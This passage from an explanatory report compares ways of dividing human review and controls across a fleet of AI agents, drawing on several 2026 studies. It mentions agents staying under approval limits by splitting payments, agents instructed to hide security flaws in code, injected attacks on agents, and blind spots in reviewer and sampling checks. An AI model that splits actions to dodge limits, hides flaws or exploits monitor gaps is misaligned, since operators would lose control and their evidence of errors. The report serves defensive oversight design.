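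|---|---|
| Below $2,500 | 0 |
| $2,500 to $12,500 | 1 |
| $12,500 to $62,500 | 2 |
| $62,500 to $312,500 | 3 |
| $312,500 to $1.56 million | 4 |

Approval limits are easy to explain and enforce, but an agent can stay below them by making several smaller payments, deliberately or not. A dollar limit also doesn't cover deletions or messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends human review of irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence actions, as well as high-impact ones. It sets a separate limit on reviewers' workload for each level of risk, so that minor requests don't use up the time set aside for serious ones.

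### Monetary-unit sampling

Auditors who can't check every invoice often use monetary-unit sampling, which selects individual dollars instead of invoices. Each dollar is equally likely to be selected, and the auditor checks the whole invoice that contains a selected dollar, so an invoice's chance of being checked is proportional to its value.

Suppose an agent makes payments worth $50 million in a month, and the auditor wants to be 95% confident that less than 2% of the money went to wrong payments. By the 3/n rule, the auditor needs to sample 150 dollars and find no errors. The auditor picks a random starting point, selects every 333,333rd dollar, and checks the payment it belongs to. Any payment of at least that size is certain to be checked, while a $10,000 payment has a 3% chance.

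This method directs attention to large payments and gives every payment some chance of a check. It works less well when the recorded value is too low. Auditors are unlikely to pick a $1 million debt that the books show as $1,000, and can't pick one that the books omit. An operator should therefore weight actions by their exposure instead of their stated amount. Audits also usually take place after the payment, so they measure errors better than they prevent them.

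An operator could use the same proportions to divide a budget for checks before payment. Suppose that 900 of the fleet's consequential actions would cost $20,000 on average if they went wrong and the other 100 would cost $920,000, so the overall mean is still $110,000. The next table shows four ways to divide $2,000 a month, with the same k for every action.

| Rule | Spending on each smaller action | Spending on each larger action | Expected monthly loss left |
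|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount for every action | $2.00 | $2.00 | $22,000 |
| Only actions above an approval limit | $0 | $20.00 | $18,000 |
| In proportion to severity | $0.36 | $16.73 | $13,400 |
| Logarithmic rule | $1.52 | $6.28 | $5,900 |

Spending in proportion to severity uses too much of the budget on reviewing the larger actions, where the later checks find almost nothing. The approval limit in the table also overspends on them, but only because it has to use the whole budget. One $2 approval for each of the 100 larger actions would cost $200 and prevent $73,600 in expected losses, so an operator with no review could sensibly start with those approvals.

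### Permission limits first, then review

All these rules assign a finite value to every loss. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) rejects this for irreversible catastrophes. Its model divides financial harm into a recoverable part, which review and reversibility can reduce, and a catastrophic part, which only prevention can reduce. The paper argues that combining everything into a single score turns a catastrophe into a finite penalty that someone could accept for a large enough gain. The organisation should therefore make catastrophic actions technically impossible and use review for the rest.

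The model assumes that review never stops a catastrophe, which is too pessimistic for harms such as a large payment to the wrong account. In the fleet, a limit saves more when some errors escape every check. If the checks fail independently, they already catch nearly all large errors, so adding a $1 million limit reduces review costs and expected losses by only about $1,060 a month. If 5% of errors escape every check, the limit saves about $4,200 a month and lowers the loss exceeded once in 1,000 years from about $4 million to at most $1 million.

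The operator has to weigh these savings against the legitimate payments that the limit blocks, though it could let staff make those payments themselves. An operator that doubts its checks are independent should still set the limit first and then spend about $4.50 on each remaining consequential action.

### Simulated reviewers who get tired

In the logarithmic rule, checking one action doesn't affect how well reviewers check the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. After that, each review lowers the detection rate by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. An automated guard scores 125 coding actions for risk and refers those above a threshold to the reviewer. The paper varies the threshold to find the safest setting.

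| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share to refer | Dangerous actions that get through | The same, if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring every action was always worse than the best setting. As the paper acknowledges, this follows from its assumed fatigue curve. Nobody has fitted that curve to real reviewers of agents' actions. The best percentages to refer also depend on the paper's unusual mix of 125 actions. One person labelled them all, and 83 (66%) either needed approval or should have been blocked. An operator has no reason to refer 64% of actions if only 0.1% of them are consequential.

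The fatigue curve is more useful for setting a reviewer's workload. Suppose one person reviews the fleet's consequential actions, about 45 each working day, and starts to tire after 25. The average detection rate would be about 91%. If a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate added about 450 harmless routine actions a day to the queue, the average would fall to 27%. The missed errors would be a much bigger problem than the extra reviewing time, so the false alarms should at least go to a different person.

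### One risk budget for a whole workflow

Several steps that look harmless can together cause harm. An agent might read a customer list, copy it to a file and email the file to an outside address. A rule applied to each step separately could allow all three.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a charge for each action with outside effects, based on the risk it adds. If the charge can't be covered, the system blocks the action, replaces it with a safer one or asks a person. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) built and tested a related system that gives a whole workflow one budget of 20 risk points.

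Before each step, the system generates 200 possible outputs, scores their risk and takes a weighted average of the worst 5%. The step may go ahead if this average doesn't exceed the remaining points. For example, a step that scores 6 would pass at the start, but not after earlier steps had used 15 points. If a step fails this check, the system tries alternatives, and it ends the task after repeated failures.

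Pan and colleagues tested the system on simulated attacks against agents. On one benchmark, averaged over four large models, the success rate of attacks placed in the user's request fell from 77% with no defence to 45% with the system. For attacks hidden in material the agent read, the rate fell from 49% to 30%. The agents did about as well on ordinary tasks as they did without the system.

In tests of weakened versions, attacks in the user's request succeeded 79% of the time when the system used average risk instead of the worst 5%, and 86% of the time without the shared budget. Both parts seem important, but the weakened versions oddly did worse than no defence at all, which makes the contribution of each part hard to judge.

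The system has several weaknesses as a guard against rare losses. A sample of 200 would miss a one-in-a-thousand outcome 82% of the time. The system also considers only one step at a time, and *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* warns that a series of separate tail-risk calculations may not give a consistent rule for the whole task. On a second benchmark, the system wrongly flagged 37% of harmless cases with one of the models. A daily cap on total payments also uses a shared budget and raises far fewer false alarms, but it covers only payments.

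### Caution that rises after a loss

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a way to adjust how cautious a system is while it operates. An agent proposes several actions, including a safe default, and a group of weaker AI models scores each one. The system subtracts a penalty from each action's usefulness, based on how far the action's scores differ from the default's, and takes the action with the highest remaining value.

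The weight on this penalty changes after every action:

new weight = old weight + step size × (loss − target)

The loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, each harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful action. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run share of harmful actions stays at or below the target, whatever situations arise, as long as enough caution always leads to the safe default.

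Researchers tested the Calibrated Collective Oversight method on 300 programming tasks. For each task, an agent wrote three solutions with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers told the agent to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution.

| Target share of harmful solutions | Actual share | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the least thorough solution | 0% | 12.0% |
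| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always use the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The actual share stayed within four percentage points of the target in every test on these tasks. But at a cautious target of 5%, the system gave up nearly all the extra tasks that the thorough solutions would have solved.

The method controls how often harm happens, not how large it is. A $10,000 error and a $10 million error would raise the weight equally if both counted as a loss of 1. The method also needs feedback about the harm fairly soon, and it becomes stricter only after that feedback arrives. Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. An operator could use it for frequent, recoverable errors and set permission limits for the rest.

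### Ranking by impact and by ease of repair

Two other studies tested simple rankings. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) asked which of 70 airline customer-service scenarios a tester should run, and how often, to find the most serious failures. They replayed 824 recorded trials and gave each scenario an impact score from 1 (reading information) to 5 (irreversible actions).

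With 50 trials, spreading them evenly across scenarios found 25% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfect choice would have found. Choosing scenarios by failure rate found 67%, choosing them by failure rate times impact found 82%, and a method that also learned from each scenario's features found 86%. With 700 trials, all the methods that used failure rates found more than 99%, so the choice between them matters mainly when the budget is small. Severities in the fleet differ by a factor of thousands, compared with five in this test, so ignoring them would probably miss a much larger share of the impact-weighted failures than it did here.

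Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, also considered how easily a reviewer could fix an error. They ranked 720 answers, half of them wrong, by the product of error probability, ease of repair and impact. For a budget of 144 reviews, this ranking selected about 102 wrong answers with a clear correction, compared with 43 when ranking by error probability alone.

But it left more severe errors unreviewed, because the most severe errors in the test tended to be the hardest to repair, and impact scores ran only from 1 to 3. Stopping an agent's error is often enough, even if nobody knows the correct action. Errors that are harder to catch may also justify more spending. If k were half as large for the fleet's consequential actions, the logarithmic rule would allocate $9.42 to each instead of $5.57.

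### Checks that measure instead of prevent

The operator also has to decide how to divide the part of the budget that it spends on measuring errors. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study an organisation that has cheap AI predictions for many questions and can afford a limited number of human answers to correct them. The best number of human answers for each question is proportional to

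√(importance × remaining variance / cost per answer)

The remaining variance is the variance in people's answers that the AI prediction doesn't explain. The rule uses a square root because the variance of an estimate falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of answers. A question that is ten times as important therefore gets about three times as many answers. A logarithm applies to missed errors instead, because they fall exponentially with review effort.

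Because the variances are unknown in advance, the method estimates them as answers come in. In simulations with 100 questions, it needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers than an even split to reach the same accuracy. On a real survey with 68 questions, the reduction was at most 4.5%, partly because the questions differed less in difficulty.

The square-root rule can give routine actions a share of the budget even when the logarithmic rule gives them nothing. If the fleet's operator knew the average severities and wanted to estimate the total expected loss, it would put about 36% of its audits on routine actions. These audits would improve the estimate but prevent little loss.

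*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing tests among the parts of an AI workflow to estimate its expected shortfall, here the average result of its worst runs. The method uses a small pilot to estimate how much each part affects the worst results, then assigns more tests to the most influential parts.

Using pilot scores to allocate tests helps only in some cases. In a simulation with ten parts, the squared error was 16% to 22% of that from even testing when only one part affected the worst runs. When all the parts mattered equally, the error was more than four times that from even testing, because the pilot used up part of the budget and gave misleading scores. A safer version that mixed in a second way of allocating tests still had a larger error than even testing in that case, but at most twice as large.

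Bourigault and colleagues also prove that targeting the tail is sometimes unnecessary. Suppose the goal is to estimate the average of the worst 10% of runs, and only 3% of runs fall short of a perfect result. The worst 10% then includes every imperfect run, plus some perfect ones. Its average rises and falls exactly with the overall mean, so the best way to estimate the mean is also the best way to estimate the tail average.

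The same reasoning applies to the fleet's individual consequential actions. Only 0.1% of them go wrong, so the worst 1% includes every error. The average loss in that group, the expected shortfall per action, is $11,000, exactly 100 times the expected loss of $110 per action. A control that reduces one reduces the other by the same proportion, so both measures rank controls in the same order. This isn't true of yearly totals, because nearly every year contains some errors.

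### No tests on heavy-tailed losses

None of these seven studies tested its rule on truly heavy-tailed losses. *Oversight Has a Capacity* uses fixed costs from 0 to 50, and Pan and colleagues use risk points. Overman and Bayati count each programming task as harmful or harmless. Ye and colleagues use survey answers and Bourigault and colleagues use rewards, both of which lie between 0 and 1. The two studies of rankings use short impact scales.

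Some of the rules would still work with heavy tails. An operator can rank actions by probability times impact if it estimates the impact from permissions, as the logarithmic rule requires. But the square-root rule needs a finite variance, which the fleet's dollar losses don't have. The operator could still use it to estimate error rates, since each action either goes wrong or doesn't.

Rules that estimate severity from past losses would work least well. Consequential errors usually look less harmful in the fleet's log than they are, so such a rule would move reviewers away from the actions that could ruin the company.
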